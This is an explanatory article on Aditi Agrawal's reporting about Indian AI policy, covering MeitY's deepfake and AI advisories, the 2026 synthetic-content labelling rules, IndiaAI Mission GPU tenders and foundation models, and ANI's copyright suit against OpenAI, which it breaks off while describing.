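# Aditi Agrawal's reporting on Indian AI regulation and the IndiaAI Mission

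## Who is Aditi Agrawal, and how does she report on technology policy?

Aditi Agrawal is an Indian journalist who reports on the laws, court cases and ministry decisions that govern the internet in India. She has worked for MediaNama, a news site about digital policy; Forbes India, a business magazine; Newslaundry, a subscriber-funded news site; and Hindustan Times, a national daily. By mid-2025 she was publishing her own newsletter, The Tech Trace, alongside freelance work. Her Hindustan Times author page listed her subjects as technology policy, online free speech, privacy, cybersecurity and surveillance, and did not list AI separately. She came to cover AI through platform regulation, because the ministry that writes India's rules for social networks also leads on the country's AI policy.

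### The law behind her beat

That ministry is the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, or MeitY, and its main statute is the Information Technology Act of 2000. Much of what MeitY does to online companies depends on the definition of an "intermediary". Alt News explained in *IT Rules amendments*, using a definition from the think tank PRS Legislative Research, that an intermediary is a service that stores or transmits data on behalf of other people. The term covers telecom operators, web hosts and cloud companies as well as social networks.

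Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries "safe harbour", which means they are not liable for what their users post if they meet certain duties. The IT Rules of 2021 list those duties, including extra ones for services with more than five million registered users. If such a service offers encrypted messaging, for instance, it must be able to identify the first person who sent a given message. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024) describes this requirement, which is called traceability.

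This arrangement lets the ministry add duties to the Rules without going back to Parliament, and a company that ignores one risks its safe harbour. Agrawal reported an example on January 17, 2023, in Newslaundry's *Content termed ‘fake’ by PIB’s fact check must be taken down* (2023). MeitY had proposed that intermediaries keep off their platforms any news that the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) had labelled false. PRS Legislative Research noted in *Amendments to IT Rules, 2021* that under the draft, intermediaries would have to remove such material to avoid liability for it. Agrawal pointed out that the duty would also reach a publisher's web host, domain registrar and telecom provider, since they are intermediaries too. According to *India* (2023), a joint statement by civil-society organisations, the ministry issued a version of the rule on April 6, 2023, limited to content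 about the central government's business. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024.

Section 69A of the Act allows MeitY to order content blocked on grounds such as national security and public order. The ministry can also issue an advisory, a letter telling companies how it expects them to behave. An advisory is neither a statute nor a rule, and lawyers often dispute whether anyone has to obey it. The best-known AI advisory was issued in March 2024.

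### From MediaNama to The Tech Trace

Agrawal wrote about message traceability for MediaNama in July and August 2019, well before the traceability requirement entered the IT Rules. A petitioner had asked the Madras High Court to link social media accounts to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and the case had become a dispute over whether WhatsApp could trace messages at all. In 2020, still at MediaNama, she covered Aarogya Setu, the government's Covid-19 contact-tracing app. She next worked at Forbes India.

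Agrawal's dated work at Newslaundry falls between September 2022 and January 2023. Her explainer on a draft telecom law, *New controls, new powers, some ambiguity* (2022), is typical of how she reads a bill. She went through the definitions and asked what each would cover. She asked whether a licence requirement for "OTT communication services" would apply to WhatsApp, and whether it would also apply to email apps. She also asked what would happen to Signal, which keeps no records of its users, if an officer demanded some. Her other Newslaundry work covered website blocking, the data protection bill and the government committee that hears appeals against platforms' moderation decisions.

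Agrawal's Hindustan Times bylines run from November 2023 to February 2025. Neither she nor the paper has published the dates she joined or left. The list of editions for her newsletter, *The Tech Trace*, shows a first issue on September 30, 2023, and no others until April 20, 2025. That gap would fit with her joining the paper in autumn 2023 and leaving in early 2025, but it is only weak evidence.

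Her work at the Hindustan Times also went beyond technology. A copy of her author page from late June 2024 lists 30 stories from the preceding six weeks. About half are about the general election (turnout figures, complaints to the Election Commission and the count). The rest cover telecom rules, cybercrime, online advertising and a proposed digital competition law. None of the 30 headlines mentions AI, nor do any of the 12 newsletter headlines up to August 2025. The six weeks of stories suggest that AI was one of many subjects she covered, although a period around an election is not a fair sample of 15 months' work.

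### How she gets her information

Agrawal relies on several kinds of source, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

Unnamed sources give Agrawal early news, and events sometimes confirm it quickly. On January 12, 2023, in Newslaundry's *Concerns on child safety, KYC, cyber-bullying* (2023), she wrote that the site "had learned" of a longer deadline for comments on draft online gaming rules. The ministry announced an extension five days later. Other stories lack such confirmation. In May 2024 she reported, citing an official, that the Election Commission had advised the Prime Minister's Office to make sure that Narendra Modi's meditation break did not breach campaign rules. Readers can't tell how many people knew of the advice or what the official stood to gain by sharing it. Without a document or a later event to support it, such a story establishes only that someone in a position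 to know made the claim.

Her accounts of meetings are easier to assess when she names the speakers, as she did after MeitY met the gaming industry on January 17, 2023. Newslaundry's *10 key takeaways from IT ministry’s consultation with the online gaming industry* (2023) attributes each demand to a person and a company, and gives the reply of Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister. In the piece, Agrawal also corrected other outlets' reports that Chandrasekhar had ruled out industry associations as self-regulatory bodies. By her account, he had said only that such a body could not appoint itself and that MeitY would have to vet it first, as the draft rules provided.

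Nobody could tell from the meeting whether any of this would happen. Chandrasekhar told the companies that he preferred an industry code of conduct to a government list of dos and don'ts. But MeitY never approved a self-regulatory body, and in March 2025 it told the Madras High Court that the gaming rules were "unenforceable" for that reason. Agrawal reported this herself, two and a half years after the plan for such rules first took shape. A minister's remarks in a consultation are good evidence of his position that day, but not of what the law will be. The closed meetings reported in her newsletter, such as one in July 2025 at which MeitY and media bodies discussed the data protection law, call for even more caution because outsiders cannot independently check who said what.

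Agrawal's reporting is easier to verify when it is based on documents. For The Tech Trace's *Edition 11* (2025), published on August 20, 2025, she reviewed a copy of a bill to ban online games played for money, which members of parliament had received late the night before. A 28-page "Draft Note for the Cabinet", undated and unsigned, was also circulating. She told readers that she was not relying on the note, and warned that the final bill differed from it on penalties and on the right to a hearing. She quoted clauses from the bill, which anyone could check once the minister had introduced it, as he was due to do that day. The bill's text did not contain all the details, because it left the registration of games and the powers of the new regulator to later rules. Those rules arrived only in April 2026, as the law firm Ikigai Law reported in *TechTicker Issue 77*.

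Court filings raise a different problem because each presents one side's argument. In June 2025 Agrawal reported that X, formerly Twitter, had asked the Karnataka High Court to strike down Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, which deals with takedown orders, arguing that it was unconstitutional and went beyond what the IT Act allows. Digipub, an association of digital news publishers, wanted to join the case and argued that takedown notices sent through a government portal called Sahyog amounted to a parallel blocking system outside the Section 69A procedure. Her stories establish that X and Digipub made these arguments and that the court let X amend its petition, but not that the arguments are right. Readers should also know that Abhinandan Sekhri, one of the parties whose inclusion the government's lawyer opposed, co-founded Agrawal's former employer, Newslaundry.

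Some of Agrawal's reporting consists of on-record interviews, which attribute positions to named people. In August 2019 she and MediaNama's founder, Nikhil Pahwa, interviewed V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, for MediaNama. Kamakoti told them that WhatsApp could trace messages without changing its encryption. WhatsApp disagreed and later sued the government, arguing that traceability would break encryption. The interview is a reliable record of what Kamakoti believed, but it could not settle the technical question. In August 2025 Agrawal interviewed S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, on matters closer to his own authority: when the gaming ban would take effect, whom it covered and how the ministry would use its blocking powers. A ministry's secretary is among the best sources on its intentions, although intentions change and courts may read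 a statute differently.

Agrawal's coverage of a block on Reuters shows why official denials need as much care as anonymous tips. On July 5, 2025, X blocked two Reuters accounts in India, citing "legal demands", the Committee to Protect Journalists reported in *X accuses India of press censorship after it blocks news outlets’ accounts* (2025). Agrawal covered the block the next day. The headline of her edition includes the word "Corrected" but doesn't say what the mistake was, and the summary line quotes MeitY's statement that the government had "no requirement" to withhold the Reuters handle. Two days later, X contradicted the ministry, saying that MeitY had requested the block, along with some 2,300 others, and had asked it to restore the Reuters accounts only "after public outcry", as Newslaundry reported in *X says Reuters handles blocked after Modi govt request* (2025). Because Agrawal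 attributed the denial to the ministry, her summary line remains an accurate record of the official position, but it doesn't show who ordered the block. The visible correction counts in her favour, since readers of the archive can see that the first version had an error.

### Her stated opinions

Agrawal usually marks her opinions as such. In the gaming bill edition, she italicised her commentary to separate it from her description of the bill. She objected mainly to the power the bill would give the central government, which could authorise officers to enter any physical or digital space and to search and arrest without a warrant. She called the provision overbroad and open to abuse. She also objected to using Section 69A against gambling sites. That section is meant for threats on the order of national security, and she thought treating every money game as such a threat would be a "massive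 dilution" of its seriousness.

In December 2022, Newslaundry published another of Agrawal's opinion pieces, *Free speech hypocrisy?* (2022), which attacked Elon Musk's suspension of journalists from Twitter. She contrasted the suspensions with his earlier promises about free speech, and noted that several of the journalists had received no warning, although Twitter's own policy called for one. She was criticizing a private owner here and a government in the gaming edition, but her complaint in both was much the same, that someone with power over speech or property was using it without fixed limits.

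The labels do not always separate news from opinion. Newslaundry classed her January 2023 story on the fact-check proposal as a report, but in it Agrawal remarked that the PIB's fact-checkers were "ostensibly not the best" at their job. She supported this judgement with cases, including one in which the PIB denied a story that police in Uttar Pradesh had told their staff to delete 52 Chinese apps, and a senior officer of the same force then confirmed the story. However, the only critic she quoted in the report runs a rival fact-checking site.

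She does not give her own view of the risks of AI in any of this work. She has written that the Indian state takes too much power over online services, but this does not establish her view on AI regulation. Someone who distrusts broad executive powers might want an AI statute in place of ministry letters, or no AI law at all.

### AI law in early 2023

Indian AI policy was unsettled in the year she joined Hindustan Times. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A month earlier, though, MeitY had presented its plan for a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act. The slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), shown in Bengaluru on March 9, called for the "definition and regulation of hi-risk AI systems" through a legal framework and institutional quality testing, but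 did not define a high-risk system. They listed algorithmic accountability, checks for security flaws, ad targeting and content moderation as matters to examine.

The two positions can be reconciled, since the government could decline to pass a law specifically about AI and still include a chapter on dangerous systems in a general internet law. But the slides went further than the statement to Parliament suggested. They listed AI as a type of intermediary, alongside search engines and online shops, proposed separate rules for each type, and raised the question of whether intermediaries should have safe harbour "at all". Classifying AI this way is awkward because safe harbour protects companies that carry other people's words, and a chatbot generates its own.

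OrissaPOST's *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation* (2023) reported that Chandrasekhar repeated the promise on high-risk AI in Mumbai on May 23, 2023, and that the government expected a first draft of the bill by early June. Two years later, the ministry had still not circulated a draft, according to Chambers' legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

No known 2023 story under Agrawal's byline covers either the parliamentary statement or the blueprint. The closest she came was in a September 2022 telecom explainer, where she mentioned in one sentence that a Digital India Act was in preparation and would replace the IT Act. Her known reporting on AI policy starts in November 2023, when the government called in the platforms over deepfakes and relied on its existing IT Rules.

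## What did she report on deepfakes, the March 2024 AI advisory and labelling rules?

On November 23, 2023, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met social media companies, technology firms and academics to discuss deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had warned about them six days earlier. Agrawal's *Centre sets deepfake crackdown in motion* (2023) appeared in Hindustan Times the next day. Vaishnaw told journalists that officials would start drafting a regulation that day and finish it "within a very short time-frame". The regulation would cover detection, prevention, reporting and public awareness.

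Agrawal also reported that Vaishnaw had not settled what form the regulation would take. He said it could be an act, new rules or an amendment to existing rules. Only an act would need a vote in Parliament. He promised "extensive public consultation" but did not clarify whether the public would see a draft.

### From a promised law to an advisory

The ministry's next formal step was an advisory issued on December 26, 2023. The government described deepfakes as misinformation powered by AI, according to FinTech BizNews' *Comply With IT Rules, Intermediaries Advised*. Rule 3(1)(b)(v) of the IT Rules already prohibited misinformation, so on this view platforms needed a reminder more than a new law. JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) reported that the advisory called for "reasonable efforts" to keep such content off platforms, including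 detection tools and cooperation with the police. MeitY likewise told Parliament that the IT Act was adequate for dealing with deepfakes, according to Chambers' *Investing in AI in India Part 3*.

But ministers went on promising new rules. On January 11, 2024, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, told Meta, Google and other companies to expect them within seven to ten days, according to "a person aware of the matter" cited in Hindustan Times' *Deepfake-related rules in 7-10 days*. Five days later he repeated the promise in public, and Agrawal (2024) quoted him in *Will act against tech firms over deepfakes*, which put the commitment on the record. He said the amendments would come in seven to eight days because platforms had not complied with the ministry's advisories. On February 14, however, he told Hindustan Times that no deepfake amendments would come before that spring's general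 election.

Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, petitioned the Delhi High Court in 2023 for regulation of deepfakes, and Rajat Sharma, a television journalist, filed a similar petition in 2024. In an order of November 21, 2024, in Rohilla's case, the judges quoted a status report from MeitY (Delhi High Court, 2024). The ministry's current projects included research on detecting fake speech, with a budget of about 4.8 million rupees. The project began in December 2021, nearly two years before Vaishnaw's meeting, so it was not a response to the promises he made there. No known story under Agrawal's byline covers the petitions.

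### The March 2024 advisory

The next advisory followed a dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot. In late February 2024, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that Gemini's answer to the question "Is Modi a fascist" had violated the IT Rules. Vaishnaw then said at an event that the government would not tolerate racial and other biases in AI models.

On March 1, MeitY issued *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), a two-page letter addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms". It required companies to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They also had to label the models as fallible and report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done. MeitY did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable", name an office to apply to, or set a time limit for a decision.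 All large language models make mistakes, so a cautious lawyer could have read the permission requirement as covering every chatbot on the market.

The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the letter "jolted the industry", and Aravind Srinivas, who heads the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". The ministers began to narrow it on March 4. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms would need permission and that startups would not, Asia Financial reported. The same day, according to Rediff's *AI Model Testing*, Vaishnaw said the advisory was not binding but insisted that companies could not release untested models to the public. Neither statement changed the text of the letter, which still applied to everyone. The exemption also came without a definition, and the law firm JSA (2024) pointed out that the line between a startup and a large platform was unclear.

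MeitY replaced the letter on March 15. The table compares the two versions. It uses the ministry's text for the first, and accounts from MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024) and the media-law site IPRMENTLAW for the second.

| Clause | March 1 | March 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Explicit government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Dropped |
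| Warning label | Required in addition to permission | Still required, and now the main condition for release |
| Consent pop-up | Suggested as a way to warn users | Still suggested, but an equivalent mechanism will do |
| Status report | Due within 15 days | Dropped, although compliance is still immediate |
| Unlawful content | Content that breaks Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | Also content that breaks other laws |
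| Deepfake metadata | Should help identify the tool used and the creator or "first originator" | Should help identify the tool used and any user or computer that alters the content |

The second version of the advisory dropped the permission requirement, so companies rather than the government would decide when a model was ready. MyInd understated this change when it described the obligations as unchanged and the language as toned down. However, the second version was wider than the first on unlawful content. The scope of the warning label requirement was also still a problem. IPRMENTLAW observed that no AI company can guarantee that its product is fully reliable, so the requirement seemed to apply to all of them.

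Hindustan Times covered both letters, but Agrawal's part in that coverage is unconfirmed. A circulating copy of its story on the first letter, "Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment", has no byline. Its story on the second, "In revised AI advisory, IT ministry removes requirement for government permission", is known mainly through links from other sites, which do not name a reporter, so both stories should be credited to the newspaper.

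The March 1 story noted that Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven kinds of prohibited content and that it was unclear which of them Gemini's answer fell under. The paper also asked Krutrim, a chatbot from the Indian company Ola, the question about Modi. Krutrim replied that its knowledge of the topic was limited, yet it gave detailed answers to similar questions about Xi Jinping and Adolf Hitler. A few prompts can't establish how a model behaves in general, but the test showed that Google's chatbot was not the only one to give odd answers about Indian politics. The paper also explained that "first originator" here meant whoever made a deepfake, whereas in the WhatsApp dispute it meant the first sender of a message.

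### Did companies have to obey?

JSA doubted that MeitY had the power to issue the advisory. The firm wrote that the IT Rules let the ministry issue guidance to publishers, but that it was unclear whether that power covered AI governance, and that Indian courts had repeatedly held that advisories are not binding. It was also unclear who the letter applied to, since neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules define a "platform", and MyInd noted that an AI model is not itself an intermediary. According to the same report, the ministry sent the revised letter to eight large services, including Google, for Gemini, and Microsoft, for OpenAI. That list fits Chandrasekhar's statement that he had large platforms in mind.

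The ministers replied that they were offering guidance. Chandrasekhar called the process an "insurance policy" for platforms, since consumers could otherwise sue them over untested products. Labels and consent notices might well help a company defend itself against such a suit. But the comparison with insurance was weak for the permission requirement, the most controversial clause, because the March 1 letter gave no legal protection to a company that obtained permission.

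The wording of the letter partly supports both sides. MeitY "advised" and "requested", but it also wrote "must", demanded compliance "with immediate effect" and warned of prosecution. But the warning concerned breaches of the Act and the Rules, neither of which required permission to launch an AI model. A company that ignored the permission clause would therefore have had a strong defence in court.

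A company may not want to test that defence. Hindustan Times reported that by the time the March 1 story appeared, Gemini was answering the question about Modi with "I'm still learning how to answer this question". The timing suggests that public criticism from ministers was enough to change the product, but doesn't prove it, because Google was dealing with complaints about Gemini's answers worldwide. According to Mondaq's *New MeitY advisory seeks prompt removal of prohibited content from platforms*, MeitY still relied on the advisory after the controversy, citing both the December 2023 letter and the March 15 letter as the basis for a later advisory on removing prohibited content.

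### The 2026 proposal to make advisories binding

Two years later, MeitY tried to settle whether its advisories had legal force. Its *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), published on March 30, proposed a new Rule 3(4) of the IT Rules that would require intermediaries to comply with any written advisory, clarification, guideline or similar document MeitY issued about their duties under the relevant part of the Rules. Compliance would count as part of the "due diligence" required by Section 79 of the IT Act, so an intermediary that ignored an advisory would risk losing safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explained that, until then, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without any clearly defined legal consequence.

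The draft does set limits on advisories, each of which would have to name its legal basis, specify whom it covers and be consistent with the Act and the Rules. MeitY called the changes "clarificatory and procedural". The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, saw a "sweeping power" to issue binding instruments, according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026). SFLC.in, a digital rights legal organisation, objected that the government must lay new rules before Parliament for thirty days but could issue an advisory with much the same force without any such step. It warned that a document like the 2024 AI advisory would be binding if the ministry issued it after the new rule took effect.

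That is probably right about labelling, which builds on duties already in the Rules, but less clearly right about permission. A company could argue that a licence to launch a model has no basis in the Act or the Rules, and so fails the draft's own test of consistency. But it would have to argue this with its safe harbour at stake, and ThePrint noted that an advisory could take effect without a court's approval.

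Rule 3(4) would also bind only intermediaries, and it is unclear whether chatbots count as intermediaries. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that a generative AI service's status depends on what the service does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). By that test, a social network with a built-in AI tool would be covered at least as a network, but stand-alone chatbots would have to be assessed case by case.

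MeitY issued a revised draft on April 21 and took comments until May 7. The proposal was still in consultation on July 1, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). In August an official said the ministry might bring the advisory rule into force separately from the rest, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported. No notification is known as of early December. The ministry has kept issuing advisories. One, covered on December 2 in Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), "calls on" platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users.

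### The 10% label and the final rules

On October 22, 2025, MeitY published draft amendments on "synthetically generated information", proposing the regulation that Vaishnaw had promised in November 2023. The draft covered any information that a computer had created or altered so that it reasonably appeared authentic. Intermediaries whose services let users make such content would have to label it, with the label covering at least 10% of the visible area or, for audio, coming within the first 10% of the running time. Two days later the Election Commission, which runs India's elections, told political parties and candidates to apply the same labelling standard to AI-made campaign material. Agrawal posted about both online, but no full article by her on either is known.

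An image 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high has 2,073,600 pixels, so the label would need to cover at least 207,360, equal to a full-width band 108 pixels deep. In a 60-second audio clip, the notice would have to come in the first six seconds. A fixed share is easy to check but suits some formats badly. The first 10% of a half-hour recording is three minutes, and the rule is unclear about whether the notice has to fill that time or only occur within it. Reposting the 60-second clip without its first six seconds would also remove the notice.

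MeitY notified the final rules on February 10, 2026, more than two years after Vaishnaw said drafting would begin immediately. They took effect on February 20, and Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* remarked on how little time this gave companies to prepare. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, noted that the ministry had dropped the 10% figure and required a "prominent" label instead, although his article wrongly presents parts of the rules as still pending.

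The definition also changed. It is longer but in some ways covers less, although Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, called it significantly expanded. The definition now covers only audio, images and video that look authentic and show a person or event in a way viewers would probably take as real, such as a fabricated video of a minister's speech. Routine good-faith editing, accessibility improvements and some educational uses are exempt, so a retouched holiday photo should need no label.

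AZB & Partners set out the main duties. Services that help people create or share synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures to stop unlawful material. They must label lawful material and attach metadata or another identifier that points to the tool that made it. Large social networks must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and make sure synthetic content is labelled before publication. An intermediary that fails in these duties may lose safe harbour. Labels and metadata were both in the disputed March 2024 advisory and are now required by law, but the advisory's demand for permission to release a model was not carried over.

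The final rules give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after a government or court order, down from the 36 hours that the October draft had kept. Platforms have two hours for certain sensitive material, such as deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent. The three-hour limit also applies to non-AI content, and Singh warned that it leaves little time for human review, so platforms may rely on automated systems that also take down parody and political commentary.

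The ministry's revised draft of April 2026 would require a clearly visible label throughout the content, which would make it harder to remove the label by trimming the start of a video. That proposal was also still in consultation on July 1.

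## What did she report on the IndiaAI Mission's chips and models, and on the dispute over training data?

While MeitY was drafting rules for AI content, it was also funding AI development in India. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on March 7, 2024, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). Part of the money pays for cheap access to graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips that most developers use to train AI. Another part supports Indian foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Two Hindustan Times stories under Agrawal's byline, from January 31 and February 17, 2025, cover the models and the chips. They are a small share of the paper's coverage of the mission, but both contain claims that can be checked against later records.

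### How the mission buys computing power

The mission approves private cloud companies, which install the chips in their own data centres and rent them out by the hour. Nineteen firms answered its first call, issued in August 2024. Officials invited 13 of them to make presentations, found 10 technically qualified and opened those firms' price bids on January 22, 2025, according to NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division.

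Each firm quotes an hourly price for every type of chip it wants to supply. The lowest quote, known as L1, becomes the price for that type, and any other firm that wants to supply it has to match that price. Grover (2025) reported in *Yotta to offer 15% discount on GPUs to match L1 offer* that Yotta, a data-centre company, planned to cut its quote for Nvidia's H100 chip by about 15% to match the L1 price.

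The table gives some of the lowest bids from the second tender, as published in PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

| Chip | On demand (rupees per hour) | One-month hire (rupees per hour) | Lowest bidder on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 323.00 | 308.00 | Yotta |
| AMD MI300X | 168.22 | 165.05 | Cyfuture |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 153.00 | 134.10 | Cyfuture |
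| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140.00 | 135.00 | Netmagic |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 57.60 | 46.80 | Cyfuture |
| Nvidia L4 | 45.07 | 29.00 | Sify |

Firms bid separately for one, two, four and eight chips of the same type, and prices did not always rise with the number of chips. The lowest bid for eight H200s was 1,125 rupees an hour, less than the 1,360 rupees for four. Users pay less than the bid price because the government subsidises them. By mid-2026 they were paying around 65 rupees per GPU hour, according to Business Standard (2026), while the average lowest bid was about 115 rupees.

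### What the February 2025 numbers counted

The IT ministry announced the first tender's lowest bids on January 30, 2025, and gave the other bidders until February 14 to match them. Agrawal (2025) reported the result three days after that deadline in *10 Firms to Provide 14,000 GPUs*, citing a senior official who asked not to be named. The ten firms had proposed 18,693 GPUs but had matched the lowest bids for only about 14,000. Yotta, E2E Networks, Tata Communications and companies that manage Amazon's cloud services already had over 10,000 of these available. Firms including Jio Platforms and CtrlS Datacenters still had to buy the other 4,000.

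Other sources support most of this. Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads* gives 14,517 as the number of GPUs offered at the lowest prices. The figure of 18,693 also appears in MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), an answer to Parliament dated February 7.

In the same answer, MeitY described 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs as "already installed" and ready for immediate use. This number is easy to confuse with Agrawal's, and is only 56 below Inc42's figure, but it measures something different. MeitY was counting chips that physically existed a week before the deadline for matching, whatever price their owners had quoted. Agrawal's official was counting chips on offer at the matched price, whether or not anyone had bought them yet.

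The two counts suggest that price kept many existing chips out of the matched pool. If 14,461 chips were installed on February 7 and only a little over 10,000 of those in the pool existed ten days later, roughly 4,000 installed chips belonged to firms that had not accepted the lowest bid for them. The official may also have used a stricter test of availability than the ministry did, for instance by leaving out chips already rented to other customers.

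### Did the missing chips arrive?

Agrawal's distinction between existing and future chips held up well. On June 16, 2025, the mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, reviewed progress with the approved firms. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* cites sources who said that Jio and CtrlS, the two companies she had named as still having to buy GPUs, had not yet deployed any. They were not late, since their deadline was August 7, but a reader who took "14,000 GPUs" to mean working machines would still have been wrong four months later.

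The companies' statements also fit the other half of her distinction. E2E told Inc42, in *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*, that all of its roughly 1,256 chips had been available from the first day. Yotta's chief executive had said in February that 6,000 of its GPUs were ready, although the company was still installing others in June. Both firms had an interest in looking prepared, so their statements are weaker evidence than a count by the mission would be.

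Official publicity often blurred the same distinction. On May 30, 2025, PIB announced that India's "national compute capacity" had crossed 34,000 GPUs. The total of 34,333 combined 18,417 approved earlier with 15,916 from the second tender. Just over two weeks later, only about 17,000, or half, were installed. The 18,417 approved earlier were about 3,900 more than the number on offer at the lowest prices after the February deadline. PIB did not explain the increase, though firms may have matched more of the prices later.

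The third tender added 3,850 chips, according to *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, published by ICAI, the chartered accountants' institute. That brings the total to 38,183, the source of the "38,000 GPUs" in most 2026 coverage. But 1,050 of the added chips are TPUs, which are Google's AI chips, and another 700 are L4s, whose lowest bid was about a seventh of the B200's. Because the total counts all these chips equally, it is a poor guide to how large a model India could train.

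### The fourth tender and the shortage of users

By late April 2026 the mission had issued a letter of intent in its fourth tender. Telecomlive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026) reports that the lowest bid for a B200 fell 10%, from 323 rupees an hour to 290.70. Executives at some of the qualified bidders doubted that firms could sustain such prices. Their worry is understandable, because a firm that matches the lowest bid gets a place on the approved list but still has to find customers.

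By October the main problem was low demand. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government was therefore likely to encourage approved firms to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. For the latest bidding round, which covered 10,000 new GPUs, it also planned to buy five years' worth of GPU time and pass it on to startups and researchers as they applied.

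This would move much of the risk from the companies to the state. The official gave example prices of 57 rupees an hour for an Intel Gaudi 2 and 168 rupees for an AMD MI300X. Five years is 43,800 hours, so paying for every hour on 10,000 chips would cost about 2,500 crore rupees at the lower price and 7,400 crore at the higher one. The budget for the whole mission is 10,372 crore. Users' fees would recover part of the cost, and the government may not commit to paying for every hour, but it would lose money on idle chips.

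ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that, according to a parliamentary answer from July 2026, the government had so far supported 237 projects and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours, enough to keep 38,000 chips busy for about ten days. The total probably leaves out some of the largest users, since a developer with 4,096 chips would use that many hours in about three months.

### Six startups in ten months

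One such developer is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, and Agrawal had earlier written about the mission's support for companies like it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model at a reported cost of $6 million, and American technology companies lost about a trillion dollars in market value. On January 30 Vaishnaw responded with plans to support Indian models. In *Govt eyes domestic AI models*, Agrawal (2025) reported his statement that six Indian startups were "positioned to release" foundation models within ten months, by the end of November. She also quoted the minister as confident of a "world-class foundational model in the next few months".

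The mission did not select Sarvam until April 26, and announced three more startups, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI, on May 30. By then, four months of the ten-month timetable had passed, and the mission had selected four startups rather than six. Sarvam and Soket were each to build a model with 120 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Gan planned a model with 70 billion, and Gnani a voice model with 14 billion.

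Some Indian models existed before the deadline. According to PIB's May release, Sarvam had already launched Sarvam-1, with 2 billion parameters, and Sarvam-M, with 24 billion. Counted generously, these add one startup to Vaishnaw's tally. No official list of releases up to the end of November 2025 has surfaced, so an exact count is not possible, but the available record falls well short of six.

The larger models were announced at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* described as built from scratch and as India's first homegrown foundation models. BharatGen, a consortium of universities and research institutes, presented a 17-billion-parameter model for 22 Indian languages. Gnani, Fractal and Tech Mahindra also announced models. All five organisations were working under the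 mission.

Vaishnaw's forecast, as Agrawal reported it, was not met even with nearly three extra months. There were five developers rather than six, and only Sarvam and Gnani were clearly startups. BharatGen is an academic consortium, Tech Mahindra is a large IT company and Fractal is already listed on the stock market. Soket and Gan, which the mission had chosen in May 2025, were not among the five. Vaishnaw was more accurate about the general direction, since Indian developers did produce sizeable models within about a year and with modest resources. Sarvam trained on 4,096 H100 chips supplied by Yotta through the mission, and its founders said that the core group building its language models had about 15 people.

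It is harder to judge whether any of the models is "world-class". Pratyush Kumar called Sarvam's model "competitive", but he is the company's co-founder. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs the firm AI & Beyond, told Business Today that the achievement was being able to build the models in India, and that comparing them with the global leaders on size missed the point. That is a different goal from the one Vaishnaw set in January 2025. The government's own account, PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), is of limited help because it lists Sarvam's blog and product pages among its sources.

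The same note lists Sarvam as one of 12 organisations selected to build models and puts its financial and computing support at 246.72 crore rupees. BharatGen received 989 crore rupees, according to Business Today. By July 2026 the government had identified 20 model proposals for support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones.

### ANI's case against OpenAI

These developers also need text to train on, and Indian publishers want payment for theirs. In November 2024 the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, the first Indian media company to do so. ANI claimed that OpenAI had copied and stored its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. It argued that putting news on a public website does not give anyone else the right to copy and exploit it. OpenAI replied that nobody can have a monopoly on facts, and that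 publishers who object can ask to be added to its blocklist. It also disputed whether Indian law applied to the training, because its servers are in the United States.

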